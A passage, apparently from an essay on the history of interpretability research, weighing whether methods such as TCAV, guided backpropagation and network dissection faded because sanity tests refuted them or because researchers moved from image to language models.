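| TCAV | Survival for comparing known cues | Rare for medical images; concept directions are common in steering | Migration |
| Network dissection | Survival in image models, since it passed the rotation test | A small line of research on image models | Both |

Guided backpropagation offers the best evidence for refutation because it became rare even in medical imaging, where researchers kept studying images. But TCAV, which hadn't clearly failed, is almost as rare there. If test results had determined which methods people kept using, the gap between the two should be larger. Some users may also have switched to Grad-CAM for convenience, because it had offered class-specific maps since 2016, two years before guided backpropagation failed its test.

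The plain gradient passed the randomisation test, and imaging researchers didn't move elsewhere, so neither refutation nor a change of field explains its limited use in imaging. Imaging researchers may prefer Grad-CAM because its smoother maps are easier to read. In language research, the gradient survived because researchers began using it to study models' internal parts instead of pixels.

The timing suggests that TCAV fell out of use more because researchers moved elsewhere than because it was refuted. Most of the evidence against it appeared in 2022 or later, after the circuits group had moved to language models. The TCAV score was also hard to apply to open-ended text.

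Researchers left network dissection behind, rather than refuting it, when they moved to text, because it depends on annotated images. They did try the idea of labelling single neurons on text, but evidence from language models showed that it worked badly there.
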